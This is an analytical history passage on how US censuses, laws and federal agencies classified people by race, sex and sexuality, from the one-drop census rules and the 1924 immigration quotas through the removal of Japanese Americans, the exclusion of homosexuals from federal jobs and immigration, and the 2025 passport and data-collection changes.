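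The 1930 instructions, which IPUMS's *1930 Census* reproduces, stated the one-drop rule. Enumerators had to record a person of mixed white and Black ancestry as "Negro" "no matter how small the percentage of Negro blood". They could record a person of white and Indian ancestry as white if the Indian share was very small or the community regarded the person as white. Any other mixture of white and nonwhite took the race of the nonwhite parent. If both parents were nonwhite, the child usually took the father's race, so the child of a Japanese father and a Filipino mother was Japanese. These rules did not follow a consistent theory of descent, but they kept the white category closed to people of mixed ancestry, with an exception only for Indian ancestry.

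The same form introduced "Mexican" as a race. The category covered people born in Mexico, or with parents born there, who were "not definitely white, Negro, Indian, Chinese, or Japanese". It did not cover the grandchildren of immigrants. The instructions did not explain how to judge whether someone was definitely white. The census director reportedly expected wealthier Mexicans to call themselves white and poorer ones to report as Mexican.

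The Mexican government and Mexican American organizations protested the 1930 census's use of "Mexican" as a racial category. Under the 1924 immigration law, being nonwhite could bar a person from permanent residence, and local officials could use it to justify segregation. In 1936 the census director ordered that "Mexicans are Whites" and allowed no further discussion. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measuring America*, this was the only change to the race instructions for 1940.

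The table applies the instructions to three people whose ancestry never changes.

| Census | One Black grandparent, three white | Child of two Mexican immigrants | Immigrant from Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Mulatto, if the trace was perceptible | Usually white | Chinese |
| 1890 | Quadroon | Usually white | Japanese |
| 1900 | Black | Usually white | Japanese |
| 1910 and 1920 | Mulatto | Usually white | Japanese |
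| 1930 | Negro | Mexican, unless "definitely" something else | Japanese |
| 1940 | Negro | White, unless definitely Indian or another race | Japanese |

### Why the categories kept changing

Many scholars have seen the census as an instrument of racial control. The political scientist Melissa Nobles argues that the "mulatto" category brought Nott's theories into the official statistics. Hochschild and Powell accept much of this account but argue that it can't explain why the categories changed so often. They traced each change between 1850 and 1930, across all groups together, using congressional debates, published census volumes and the bureau's archives, and identified three motives. Politicians wanted partisan advantage and control over the census. Statisticians wanted results that their professional peers would respect. Many politicians and statisticians also held strong beliefs about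 racial hierarchy.

These motives sometimes conflicted. In 1890 Congress required the census to record fractions of ancestry, and the officials who collected them disowned the results. In 1910 Roland Dixon, a Harvard anthropologist and polygenist, ran a special census of Indians in which enumerators recorded each person's Indian, white and Black ancestry as fractions adding up to one. His theory implied that people of mixed ancestry would die out, but the returns showed their numbers increasing much faster than those of "full-blood" Indians, and he published that result.

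Dropping "mulatto" from the census in 1930 also served more than one purpose. The bureau's stated reason was that the counts were "not even approximately accurate", but officials had known this for decades. By 1930 southern states had adopted one-drop laws and no longer needed an intermediate category. Black leaders wanted a single category for their own reasons. In 1900 W. E. B. Du Bois had urged the census to count everyone of African descent together, and others saw the division between black and mulatto as a threat to solidarity. Congress, the press and academics did not object when the category disappeared.

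This is strong evidence against the idea that a single interest designed the census categories. It is weaker evidence of how much each motive mattered, because the records often don't include reasons. Congress recorded no purpose for the 1890 fractions beyond noting that they were inexpensive and "desired by scientists". Hochschild and Powell say that the mixture of motives can explain decisions in retrospect but could not have predicted them. They also conclude that the resulting categories, however confused, kept white people at the top of the hierarchy. A label's origin can therefore be non-neutral even when its creators disagreed about its purpose.

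### Hoffman's death rates

In 1881 Prudential, which sold life insurance to many working-class families, cut the benefits on Black customers' policies by a third while charging the same weekly premiums. Massachusetts banned such discrimination in 1884, and several other northern states followed. Prudential hired the statistician Frederick Hoffman in 1894. Two years later the American Economic Association published his *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, which gave insurers a statistical case for treating Black Americans as bad risks.

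Hoffman began with a simple ratio:

death rate = deaths in a year ÷ population

Hoffman took deaths by color mainly from city records and population by color from the census. Black death rates were much higher than white ones in city after city. He argued that living conditions could not account for the gap and attributed it to inherited racial traits, citing evidence that included measurements of Civil War soldiers' lungs. In the census, the Black population grew by 35% in the 1870s but by only 13.5% in the 1880s, and he concluded that the race was heading toward extinction. If so, no insurer could expect Black customers' mortality to improve.

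The gap in death rates was real, but its size was uncertain. If a census misses seven of every hundred Black residents, a true rate of 30 deaths per thousand appears as about 32. Unrecorded deaths lower the calculated rate. City records also provided little information about the countryside, where about four in five Black Americans lived.

The growth figures were much worse evidence because the 1870 census had missed many Black southerners in the disorder after the Civil War. The undercount exaggerated growth in the 1870s and made growth in the 1880s appear to collapse. Kelly Miller, a Black mathematician at Howard University, challenged Hoffman's reading of the census in an 1897 review. The Black population grew by 18% in the 1890s, according to the 1900 census.

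Du Bois attacked Hoffman's causal claim, noting that some European cities had death rates as high as those of Black Americans and nobody attributed them to race. Hoffman reified race when he inferred that it caused high Black mortality. He had no data comparing Black and white people with the same income, housing and medical care, so he could not separate the effects of ancestry from those of poverty and segregation.

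Prudential's cut came fifteen years before Hoffman's book, so the book can't have caused it. The book did help insurers defend a policy that state legislatures had begun to ban. Many large companies continued to refuse Black applicants or charge them higher premiums well into the twentieth century.

### The arithmetic of national origins

The Immigration Act of 1924 used census counts to decide how many people could enter from each country. A 1921 law had set each European country's annual quota at 3% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States, as counted in the 1910 census. The 1924 act lowered the share to 2% and used the 1890 census, taken before most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived.

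The Immigration Act of 1924 cut Italy's annual quota from 42,057 to 3,845. Lowering the quota from 3% to 2% of the Italian-born population counted in the census would alone have reduced it to about 28,000. Most of the cut came from using the 1890 census instead of the 1910 census, though both were official counts.

Critics complained that the 1890 base was arbitrary, and the act provided for a permanent formula to replace it:

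quota = 150,000 × (1920 inhabitants with that national origin ÷ all 1920 inhabitants counted)

The smallest quota was 100. The act left most of the nonwhite population out of the count of national origins used in the formula. It excluded immigrants from the Western Hemisphere and their descendants, people ineligible for citizenship and their descendants, the descendants of "slave immigrants", and the descendants of American Indians.

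A board of officials under Joseph Hill, a Census Bureau statistician, had to estimate the national origins of the white population. No census had asked people where their distant ancestors came from, so the board divided the white population of 1920, about 95 million, in two. It estimated that descendants of the white population of 1790 accounted for the equivalent of about 41 million people. It attributed the rest to later immigration, using arrival records and census data on people's birthplaces and their parents' birthplaces.

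The board relied on surnames in the 1790 returns to divide the older part by nationality. The National Archives' *1790 Census Records* lists six places for which no schedules survive, including Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. The Census Bureau had partly replaced Virginia's schedules with state enumerations and tax lists from the 1780s. Names were also a poor guide, because a German family called Schmidt could have become Smith. An early bureau classification put the English share of the 1790 white population at more than 80%. Scholars engaged by the American Council of Learned Societies to check it reduced the figure to about 60%.

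In the final calculation, Great Britain and Northern Ireland accounted for 39.2 million of the 89.5 million people counted. The formula then gives:

150,000 × 39.2 ÷ 89.5 ≈ 65,700

The official immigration quota for Great Britain and Northern Ireland rose from 34,007 to 65,721. Germany's fell from 51,227 to 25,957, and Italy's rose to 5,802. The three cabinet secretaries responsible for the calculation had warned that the historical data raised serious doubts about it, but the quotas took effect in July 1929.

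The exclusions affected the quotas more than any error in the surnames. The 1920 census counted about 10.5 million Black Americans. If the board had included them in the total and treated their origin as African, Africa's share would have been about 15,700 places a year. Instead, most African countries and territories received the minimum quota of 100 each. To apply the formula, the board needed a racial label for every resident, which enumerators had assigned largely by looking at people.

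Congress could have chosen a different base year or no quotas at all, but officials could not have applied the quota formula without a national table by race and birthplace. The table's precision made the quotas look like a measurement of the country rather than a policy choice.

### The 1940 census and the removal of Japanese Americans

Before the 1930 census, the Census Bureau's deputy director wrote to a Texas lawyer to encourage Mexican Americans to cooperate, citing "the impossibility of the information they give being used against them". Twelve years later, the bureau helped the army locate people by race.

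Enumerators in 1940 recorded Japanese ancestry under the 1930 rules, which classified a child with one Japanese and one white parent as Japanese. The Census Bureau transferred the answers to punched cards, which machines could sort by race and place. On December 9, 1941, two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the bureau released its first tabulation of the Japanese population. Counts for cities and for counties on the Pacific coast followed within days.

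In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to exclude people from military areas. The Census Bureau sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to the army's western headquarters in San Francisco and supplied counts for areas as small as city blocks. The army used the counts to divide the coast into districts with roughly a thousand people of Japanese ancestry in each, then posted orders telling them to register and report for removal. It sent more than 110,000 people to camps, about two-thirds of them American citizens. In its final report, the army called the census its most important source of information before the removal.

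A table of counts can identify people without naming them. If it shows one Japanese household on a block, anyone who visits the block can find that household. For decades the bureau stressed that it had protected individual answers. In 2000 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published archival evidence of how closely it had worked with the army. The bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, then apologized and acknowledged that senior staff had cooperated on their own initiative.

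Anderson and Seltzer found in 2007 that the Treasury Department, which oversaw the Secret Service, had asked the Census Bureau in August 1943 for the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, DC, area. The bureau provided 79 names with addresses and other details in about a week. The disclosure was legal because Congress had suspended the confidentiality of census records in a war powers act of March 1942.

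It is still disputed whether the bureau also gave names from the West Coast to the army, and no one has produced such a list. In January 1942 the census director told advisers that he would help the military check on individuals if it found people missing, and from March the law would have allowed the bureau to share names.

Historians also differ on how much the tabulations mattered. The tabulations made the removal faster and easier to plan. But the orders applied to everyone of Japanese ancestry and required people to come forward themselves, so the army could probably have carried out the removal with rougher figures. Hawaii shows that a count was not enough to cause a removal. The 1940 census found about 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry there, more than a third of the population, and the army detained fewer than 2,000 of them. Their labor was essential to the islands' economy.

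### Who chooses the answer

Sources differ on when Americans began to choose their own race on the census. Pew Research Center's *The changing categories the U.S. census has used to measure race* gives 1960, and Hochschild and Powell give 1970. The forms and instructions show that the change was gradual.

Enumerators still wrote down the answers in 1950. The instructions that IPUMS reproduces told them to assume that relatives in a household shared the race of whoever answered the door, and to ask only about unrelated members, such as a maid. The bureau also ran experiments that year in Ohio and Michigan. According to the National Academies, households in some districts filled in their own forms, and in others the bureau assigned enumerators in a way that let it measure how much the answers varied with the person collecting them. The bureau was therefore interested at least partly in accuracy,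 and not only in people's right to describe themselves.

In 1960 the post office delivered a form to each household, and one member could fill it in for the whole family. An enumerator then came to collect it. IPUMS's *1960 Census* explains that enumerators copied the answers onto the official forms and interviewed people who had left the form blank or made mistakes. They could still complete the race question by observation. Their instructions were to record Puerto Ricans and Mexicans as white unless they were "definitely" of another race, and to classify Asian Indians as "Other".

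The U.S. Census Bureau's *1970 Census Instructions to Enumerators* described all the answers as designed for self-identification, but it also let enumerators fill in blanks by observation. Its list of corrections for answers that did not fit had enumerators change "Chicano", "Mexican American" or "Brown" to "White".

Self-identification mainly improved neutrality as measurement. It removed most of the variation between enumerators, which had made the mulatto counts useless, and it gave the person described, or at least a relative, more authority over the answer than an enumerator. It had little effect on neutrality in origin, because people still chose from categories that officials had drawn up. It also did not control how answers were used, since a self-reported answer can go into a quota or a map of city blocks as easily as an enumerator's.

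In 2000 the census let people mark more than one race, following a 1997 revision of Directive 15, the federal standard for racial categories. Until then the census had recorded one race for each person and changed only the rule for doubtful cases. The 1930 instructions counted people of mixed white and nonwhite parentage as nonwhite. In 1970 the bureau used the father's race when people of mixed parentage were in doubt, and in 1980 and 1990 it used the mother's when they could not give a single answer. By ending the requirement to have one race, on which the one-drop rule had also depended, the new question did more than the earlier changes to remove the exclusionary purpose built into the categories. Politics still shaped the form. Hochschild and Powell report that African American organizations influenced the decision to allow several answers instead of adding a single "multiracial" box,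 and that a Hispanic member of Congress preserved the option "Some other race".

The change improved measurement for people who had previously had to leave out part of their ancestry, but it made the data harder to use. With six boxes and at least one marked, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible answers, and the separate question on Hispanic origin doubles that to 126. Comparisons with earlier censuses became less exact, because someone who marked one race in 1990 could mark two in 2000. Analysts who need a single value of A for each person must decide how to classify people who marked more than one race. If they count everyone who marked "White" and "Black" as Black, they apply the 1930 rule again. By Pew's figures, non-Hispanic people who reported two or more races rose from about 1.6% of the population in 2000 to 4.1% in 2020.

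## Government files on gender and sexuality

Every federal census since 1790 has separated at least some men from women, but none has included a question about sexual orientation. Nearly every American form had a box for sex, and legislatures openly used sex to decide who could vote, sign a contract or serve on a jury. Government records usually listed homosexuality as a crime or a diagnosis. For much of the twentieth century, a person with such a record could lose a job, veterans' benefits or the right to stay in the country because of it.

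Legislators kept redrawing the lines between races, as Virginia did when it changed the fraction of Black ancestry that made a person legally "colored", but they rarely needed to define who was a woman. Disputes about sex mostly concerned which rights women had, while in disputes about sexuality, people usually fought to avoid being labeled homosexual.

### Sex in the law

English colonists brought the doctrine of coverture, under which marriage absorbed a woman's legal identity into her husband's. Her husband controlled her wages and owned her movable property, and she could not make a contract or sue without him. A widow or a single woman could do all of these things, so a woman's rights depended on her marital status as well as her sex. Enslaved couples had no legal marriage, so coverture did not apply to them, and in Virginia their children took the mother's status.

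Mississippi began to let wives hold property in 1839, and other states followed, but some legal limits on married women lasted much longer. In 1869 the Illinois Supreme Court refused Myra Bradwell a license to practice law, at first because a married woman's contracts did not bind her and then because she was a woman. The US Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1873. Until the 1980 census, the Census Bureau counted the husband as head of any household that included a married couple, even if the couple had named the wife.

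New Jersey let women with enough property vote until 1807, when its legislature limited voting to white men. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment put the word "male" into the Constitution for the first time, in a clause on voting. In 1875 the Supreme Court ruled that women were citizens but that citizenship did not include the right to vote. The Nineteenth Amendment reversed that result in 1920.

Even after women could vote, some states treated them differently from men in jury selection. Florida put men on its jury lists automatically but listed a woman only if she asked the clerk. In Hillsborough County, about 220 of 46,000 registered women had asked when an all-male jury convicted Gwendolyn Hoyt of killing her husband. The Supreme Court upheld Florida's system in 1961, reasoning that women were still the center of home and family life. It rejected a similar system in Louisiana in 1975.

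In 1907 Congress applied the logic of coverture to nationality. An American woman who married a foreigner took his nationality, while an American man who married a foreigner kept his own. Ethel Mackenzie, who was born in California, married a British subject and stayed in San Francisco. When she tried to register to vote in 1913, officials turned her away as an alien, and the Supreme Court ruled against her in 1915 because she had married voluntarily, knowing the consequences. The Cable Act of 1922 let most women who married foreigners remain citizens. But until 1931, a woman lost her citizenship if she married a man whose race barred him from naturalizing. After the rulings against Takao Ozawa and Bhagat Singh Thind, that group included Japanese and Indian immigrants, so the government's racial label for a husband could decide his wife's nationality.

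Newspapers sorted job advertisements into "Help Wanted: Male" and "Help Wanted: Female". The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination by both race and sex, and the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) soon barred advertisements sorted by race. It allowed columns sorted by sex until 1968. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Pittsburgh order that stopped a newspaper from using them.

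Some forms collected different facts about men and women. In *SCOTUS Echoes Plessy v Ferguson in Greenlighting Trump's Transphobic Passport Policy* (Dorf on Law, 2025), the law professor Michael Dorf describes his 1960s birth certificate from New York City. The city asked for the father's occupation but not the mother's, and asked only the mother how many children she already had. The certificate therefore does not record that his mother was a high school teacher.

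These laws are strong evidence that sex labels were not neutral in use, but weaker evidence that they were not neutral as measurements, since two clerks would nearly always have agreed on whether an applicant was a woman. That agreement made the exclusions easy to enforce. Legislators decided that so many rights should depend on sex, but they did not invent the distinction in order to exclude women, the way Virginia's assembly had invented a one-sixteenth threshold.

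### Whether the state made the category

Early American sodomy laws punished an act, regardless of who committed it. In *The Straight State* (2009), the historian Margot Canaday examines how federal officials came to see homosexuals as a kind of person, using the records of immigration officials, the military and the agencies that paid federal benefits.

Canaday finds that at the start of the twentieth century these officials had no settled category for homosexuals. Immigration inspectors who suspected a man of perversion might exclude him as likely to become a "public charge", a rule meant for the poor. They often treated same-sex acts, effeminate manners and unusual bodies as signs of a general degeneracy. The federal bureaucracy grew while doctors and the public were adopting the idea of a homosexual type, and by the 1940s and 1950s agencies had written explicit rules against homosexuals.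 Canaday argues that these rules helped to form homosexual identity, as well as excluding people who already thought of themselves as a group. A soldier or immigrant asked whether he was a homosexual had to answer in the government's terms.

George Chauncey's *Gay New York* (1994) gives a different account of where the categories came from. He describes a large, visible gay world in New York before the Second World War, with its own vocabulary. Effeminate men were called "fairies", while many working-class men who had sex with them were considered normal as long as they took the masculine role. Men who called themselves "queer" often disliked the fairies' manners. Chauncey argues that these distinctions developed in neighborhoods, bars and lodging houses, with little influence from doctors' theories. The historian John D'Emilio had earlier emphasized wages, which let people live apart from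 their families and find one another in cities.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Chauncey also thinks that policing in the 1930s forced gay life into hiding. They disagree about how much of the identity people had already created themselves. Federal records can't settle this, since they begin only when an official took an interest in someone, and Chauncey also had to rely heavily on reports by police and private anti-vice investigators. The records do support Canaday's narrower claim that officials created a legal status, with its own penalties, that had not existed in 1900.

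### Screening and discharge

During the Second World War, military psychiatrists were supposed to screen out homosexual recruits. Allan Bérubé reports in *Coming Out Under Fire* (1990) that examiners rejected fewer than 5,000 of about 18 million men for this reason. The military later discharged about 9,000 people for homosexuality. Commanders often used a "blue" discharge, named after the color of its paper, which was neither honorable nor dishonorable and needed no court-martial.

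The army gave blue discharges to many kinds of unwanted soldiers, so having one did not prove that anyone had called the holder a homosexual, though an employer might suspect it. The army issued about 48,600 blue discharges between December 1941 and June 1945, 22% of them to Black soldiers, who made up 6.5% of the army.

In 1945 the Veterans Administration denied benefits under the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education and home loans, to anyone with an undesirable discharge for homosexual acts or "tendencies". Congress had excluded only people with dishonorable discharges. Canaday treats the Veterans Administration's rule as the first federal policy to explicitly exclude homosexuals from welfare benefits. Because the rule covered "tendencies", officials could refuse benefits to a veteran whom no one had accused of a sexual act.

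### "Psychopathic personality"

The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 barred foreigners "afflicted with psychopathic personality" and did not mention homosexuality. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boutilier v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1967) traces how the phrase came to cover it. An earlier version of the bill had excluded "homosexuals or sex perverts". The Public Health Service, whose doctors examined immigrants, advised Congress that "psychopathic personality" was already broad enough to include them. Congress dropped the words, but the Senate committee noted that it still intended to exclude "all aliens who are sexual deviates".

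Clive Boutilier moved from Canada to New York in 1955, at 21. His mother, stepfather and three of his siblings also lived in the United States. When he applied for citizenship in 1963, he disclosed a 1959 arrest on a sodomy charge that had later been reduced and dismissed. The government asked for a second affidavit about his sexual history. He wrote that he had had sex with men three or four times a year before he entered the country, and with women three or four times in all.

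The government sent the affidavit to the Public Health Service, whose doctors certified that he had been a "psychopathic personality, sexual deviate" at the time of entry. They had never examined him, and he twice declined an examination. His own psychiatrists agreed that he was homosexual but denied that he was a psychopath. Justice Tom Clark, writing for six justices, held that this made no difference because Congress was "not laying down a clinical test, but an exclusionary standard".

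The reasoning was circular. Congress had relied on the doctors' view that the term included homosexuals, the doctors applied the term as Congress intended, and the Court then treated their certificate as support for the deportation. No one had to show that Boutilier had the traits that psychiatrists associated with psychopathy, such as lack of remorse. The certificate also did not take into account his relations with women. A few sexual encounters with men determined the label whatever else was in his history, much as one ancestor could determine a person's race in Virginia.

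Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, warned that a label like this "may mean only an unpopular person". He quoted the biologist Alfred Kinsey, who estimated that at least 37% of American men had had at least one homosexual experience after the beginning of adolescence. Kinsey's sample was not random, and later surveys produced much lower figures, but Douglas's argument depended only on a single experience being too common to define a class of psychopaths. His opinion nonetheless called homosexuality the product of "arrested development".

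In 1965, while Boutilier's case was pending, Congress added "sexual deviation" to the list of exclusions, after a federal appeals court had found the older phrase too vague. Congress repealed the exclusion in 1990.

### "Sexual perversion"

In 1950 a State Department official told senators that the department had removed 91 homosexuals as security risks. A Senate subcommittee investigated and reported in December that federal agencies had handled 4,954 cases of alleged homosexuality or other "sex perversion" since the start of 1947, of which 4,380 were in the armed forces. The subcommittee argued that homosexuals were open to blackmail, and its main example was an Austrian intelligence officer from before the First World War. It conceded that no outward trait reliably identified a homosexual, so investigators would have to depend on arrests, informers and confessions.

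President Dwight Eisenhower made the policy general in April 1953. The preamble of his order, *Executive Order 10450* (American Presidency Project, 1953), required federal employees to be "reliable, trustworthy, of good conduct and character". Mattachine Society of Washington, D.C.'s *Notoriously Disgraceful Conduct* (2025) reproduces the clause that listed "sexual perversion" alongside drug addiction and habitual drunkenness as grounds for investigation. The order did not define the phrase. According to OutHistory's *President Eisenhower issues Executive Order 10450*, people commonly took it to cover any homosexual behavior, and over the next twenty years agencies used the order to investigate and dismiss many thousands of gay, lesbian and bisexual employees.

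Estimates of the total range from about 5,000 to tens of thousands. The total is uncertain partly because many employees resigned when investigators first approached them, and their files might record a voluntary departure.

Franklin Kameny, an astronomer at the Army Map Service, lost his job in 1957 after investigators found a record of an arrest in San Francisco. He sued, lost, and in 1961 co-founded the Mattachine Society of Washington. In 1969 a federal appeals court required agencies to show some connection between an employee's homosexual conduct and the work. The Civil Service Commission ended the general ban on gay employees in 1975. According to doc.surf's *Executive Order 10450*, President Bill Clinton repealed the order's language on employment and sexual orientation in 1998, and President Barack Obama revoked the whole order in 2017.

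### The diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association published the first edition of its diagnostic manual in 1952, the year of the immigration act. That edition classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic" personality disturbance. The second edition, in 1968, listed it as a sexual deviation.

Psychiatrists had based the diagnosis largely on patients. Kinsey, in the passage that Douglas quoted, compared this to measuring how common tuberculosis is by counting cases in a tuberculosis sanitarium. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker tested the diagnosis in a study published in 1957. She recruited 30 homosexual men who were not in therapy and matched them with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, education and intelligence. All of them took standard personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblots. Experts who did not know which men were which rated the two groups as equally well adjusted, and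 could not pick out the homosexual man in each pair better than chance. Hooker's sample was too small and selective to show how common mental illness was among gay men. But the experts did not find a disorder in all 30 homosexual men, as they should have if homosexuality were itself a disorder.

After protests at its meetings and a review of the evidence, the American Psychiatric Association's board removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders in December 1973. Opponents forced a vote of the members, who upheld the decision by 5,854 to 3,810. Critics have cited the ballot as proof that the change was political, but it is poor evidence for the original diagnosis, which nobody had tested on a representative sample.

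In 1979 the Surgeon General told Public Health Service doctors to stop certifying homosexuals as ill, which removed the medical justification for excluding them from the United States. Immigration officials kept the exclusion rule. They announced in 1980 that they would not ask arriving travelers about homosexuality but would still exclude anyone who volunteered it. For the next ten years, whether officials labeled a traveler homosexual depended on whether the traveler mentioned it.

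### Whom the files missed

Government files are good evidence of official procedure but very poor evidence of how many gay people there were or what their lives were like. Boutilier's file, for example, shows which office classified him, when, by what definition and from what documents.

The wartime screening shows the size of the gap. Douglas's opinion cited an estimate that one man in 25 in Britain was homosexual. If the same share held among the 18 million Americans examined for service, there were 720,000 homosexual men among them, and examiners recorded fewer than 5,000:

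5,000 ÷ 720,000 ≈ 0.7%

The one-in-25 figure is a rough guess, but even if the true share were one in 100, examiners would still have missed more than 97%. The few they caught were not a random sample. Police arrested men in parks and bars far more often than women in private homes, and some recruits claimed to be homosexual to avoid service. A historian who treated the files as a representative sample would conclude that gay Americans were mostly men and often in trouble with the police.

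From 1951 the FBI ran a "Sex Deviates" program that passed allegations to employers. In the late 1970s it destroyed more than 300,000 pages of the program's files.

The census collected little information about gay people and sometimes altered what it did collect. In 1990, when two people of the same sex reported that they were married, the Census Bureau usually changed the sex of one of them, so the published tables showed a married couple of opposite sexes. In 2000 the bureau instead relabeled such couples as unmarried partners. It was trying to correct errors, and some of these reports probably were errors, because even a small rate of mistakes among tens of millions of married couples can produce more false reports than there are genuine same-sex couples. But the bureau applied the same rule to mistaken and accurate reports, so it also discarded true answers.

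### The order of January 2025

By the 2020s many federal forms let people report a gender identity, and passports allowed an X. President Donald Trump reversed this on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. *Executive Order 14168* (2025), printed in the Federal Register, recognizes two sexes, which it calls unchangeable. It defines a female as a person "belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell" and a male as a person belonging to the sex that produces the small one. Agency forms must list male or female and may not request gender identity. The order also applies its definitions to passports, visas and the personnel records of federal employees. Its stated aims include protecting single-sex spaces for women and basing policy on "biological truth".

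No one records sex at conception, so in practice the government relies on documents made at or after birth, when a doctor or midwife looked at the baby. Sex as the order defines it and sex as recorded at birth match for nearly everyone but can differ for some intersex people. A person with complete androgen insensitivity, for example, has XY chromosomes and internal testes but looks female at birth. The order's definition arguably makes this person male, while the birth certificate lists them as female.

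Federal immigration policy has followed the same rule. In April 2025, USCIS's *Recognizing Male and Female Sexes* (2025) directed immigration officers to recognize only two biological sexes when they decide applications and issue documents.

### Passports

Passport rules changed repeatedly even before 2025. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Orr* (2025) describes the changes in order, and the table shows how they apply to a transgender woman whose birth certificate lists her as male.

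| Period | What decided the sex marker | Her marker |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | Sex at birth | M |
| 1992 to 2010 | Evidence of surgery | F only after surgery |
| 2010 to 2021 | A doctor's certificate of treatment for gender transition | F with a certificate |
| 2021 to January 2025 | The applicant's choice | F if she chose it |
| Since January 2025 | Sex at birth, judged from documents | M, apart from applicants a court order protected for part of 2025 |

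Over three decades the State Department moved from assigning people's sex toward letting them identify it themselves, then reversed course in a few days. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the new policy for most affected applicants in June 2025. On November 6 the Supreme Court let the government enforce it while the case continued. The majority compared sex at birth to country of birth, saying that in both cases the government merely attests to "a historical fact."

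Dorf replied that the passport has a field for "sex", not for "sex at birth", so a reader will take the entry as a description of the holder now. He added that choosing which fact to print can be discriminatory even if the fact is accurate. The majority's point is stronger on measurement, because two clerks who read the same birth certificate will usually agree, whereas self-selected markers can change. But a passport exists to match a document to the person carrying it, and sex at birth can be less useful for that than a self-selected marker. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent reports that airport officers had accused two of the plaintiffs of presenting fake documents. She also noted that the government had offered no evidence of problems caused by the earlier markers.

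The passport policy remained in force in late 2026. In September, the ACLU, which represents the plaintiffs, reported on its *Orr v. Trump* page that the case was back in the trial court and that the exchange of evidence would last until at least spring 2027. The State Department's *Sex Markers in Passports* explains that officials decide an applicant's sex from supporting documents and records of earlier passports.

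In October 2026 the journalist Aleksandra Vaca described the department's newly published instructions to its staff in *Trump's State Department Admits to Investigating All Passport Applicants*. She explains that staff do no extra research unless they see an "indicator" of an earlier change, such as conflicting markers in old applications. If they do, they decide which of the conflicting documents is more likely to show sex at birth, and they can ask for hospital, religious or early school records. Walter Plecker's office in Virginia likewise searched old registers for entries that contradicted what people reported about themselves. Plecker altered birth records to fit a theory that was not in the statute, whereas passport staff follow a written rule. Both treat the oldest entry as the true one, although it is also only what someone wrote down.

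### Surveys

The order also led agencies to collect less data on sexual orientation and gender identity. Bouton and Redfield (2026), in *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, counted about 360 federal data collections that removed at least one measure of either between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 338 had included questions about gender identity. Agencies made 83% of the changes through a procedure for minor corrections that skips public comment, and only 34 through formal notice and comment.

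The order defines sex and gender identity as different things, which would be a reason to record both. Many surveys had done so with a two-step question that asks for sex at birth, then current gender. Of the collections that dropped gender identity, 144 had used this format. Without the second question, transgender respondents remain in the data, but analysts cannot identify them or compare their income or health with other people's.

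Sixty-two collections also removed a measure of sexual orientation, although the order did not require them to. The National Youth Tobacco Survey kept its question but replaced answers that had included gay, bisexual, asexual and unsure with two, "Straight or heterosexual" and "Not heterosexual". The second answer merges groups that may smoke at different rates and describes people only by what they are not. Some versions of the Adult dataset record race in the same way, as White or Non-White.

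In *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau*, Medina (2026), who advocates collecting these data, reports that the bureau halted its research on adding gender identity to the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. She also reports that the Bureau of Justice Statistics proposed removing questions about anti-transgender hate crimes from its national crime survey but kept them after objections. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration scrubs data on gender-based bullying from school civil rights survey* (2026), in September 2026 the Education Department released figures from its survey of nearly every public school, leaving out all data on nonbinary students and on bullying over gender identity.

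Files on individual transgender people still existed, and the military used them. In 2025 the Defense Department barred people with a diagnosis or history of gender dysphoria, the distress that can come from a mismatch between a person's gender identity and sex at birth. It had counted 4,240 service members with the diagnosis and planned to search medical records for others who did not come forward. Doctors had recorded the diagnosis so that patients could get treatment. *Federal appeals court rules White House illegally banned trans troops* (Reberkenny, 2026) reports that a panel of the appeals court in Washington, DC, found in June 2026 that the ban likely violates service members' constitutional rights. *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration's Bid* (National Center for LGBTQ Rights, 2026), from lawyers for the plaintiffs, reports that on November 17 the court refused to suspend its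 ruling while the administration asks the Supreme Court to take the case, and ordered the ruling to take effect immediately.

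## Statistical studies of how labels were assigned and what they caused

Statutes, census instructions and personnel files show how officials meant to sort people, but not how often a person's label changed from one record to the next or how much the label affected that person's life. Economists and sociologists study both questions by linking records made of the same person at different times. A wrong link can look like a changed label, so many disputes in this research are about error.

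### Black men whom the census later recorded as white

Some light-skinned Black Americans escaped segregation by "passing", or living as white. This usually meant moving away and cutting off relatives who could not pass. Estimates of how many people did so range from hundreds to millions.

Dahis, Nix and Qian (2019), in *Choosing Racial Identity in the United States, 1880-1940*, took a random tenth of the Black males under 55 in each available census from 1880 to 1930 and looked for them in the next available one. A match had to have the same first and last name, the same birthplace and an age within three years of the expected one, but could be recorded as any race. The researchers kept a pair only if each man was the other's sole match. Enumerators had recorded 16.6% of the linked men as white at the second census. Scaling up from this share, the researchers estimate that more than 300,000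 men were reclassified as white over the whole period.

The method linked only 8.6% of the Black men, however. If none of the others passed, the rate for all Black men is much lower:

0.086 × 0.166 ≈ 1.4%

False matches are the main weakness. Suppose a Black man named George Carter dies in 1915. If the 1920 census lists only one George Carter of the right age and birthplace, and he is white, a forward search will wrongly count the dead man as passing for white. The backward search usually catches the mistake, because the white George Carter should also appear in the 1910 census, but it can fail if a clerk misspelled his name in 1910. Without the backward search, the apparent rate of passing rises to 26.8%. *The Fluidity of Race* (Nix and Qian, 2015) used one-way searches for its earlier estimate that over 19% of Black males passed at some point in their lives.

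*Spurious Mobility in Imperfectly Linked Historical Data* gives a range of 15% to 40% for false matches in linked census data. Ó Gráda, Anbinder and colleagues (2024) found that between a third and a half of the links from the first generation of automated methods were false for Irish immigrants. Errors on that scale could produce the whole result:

apparent passing = share of links that are false × share of false links that reach a white man

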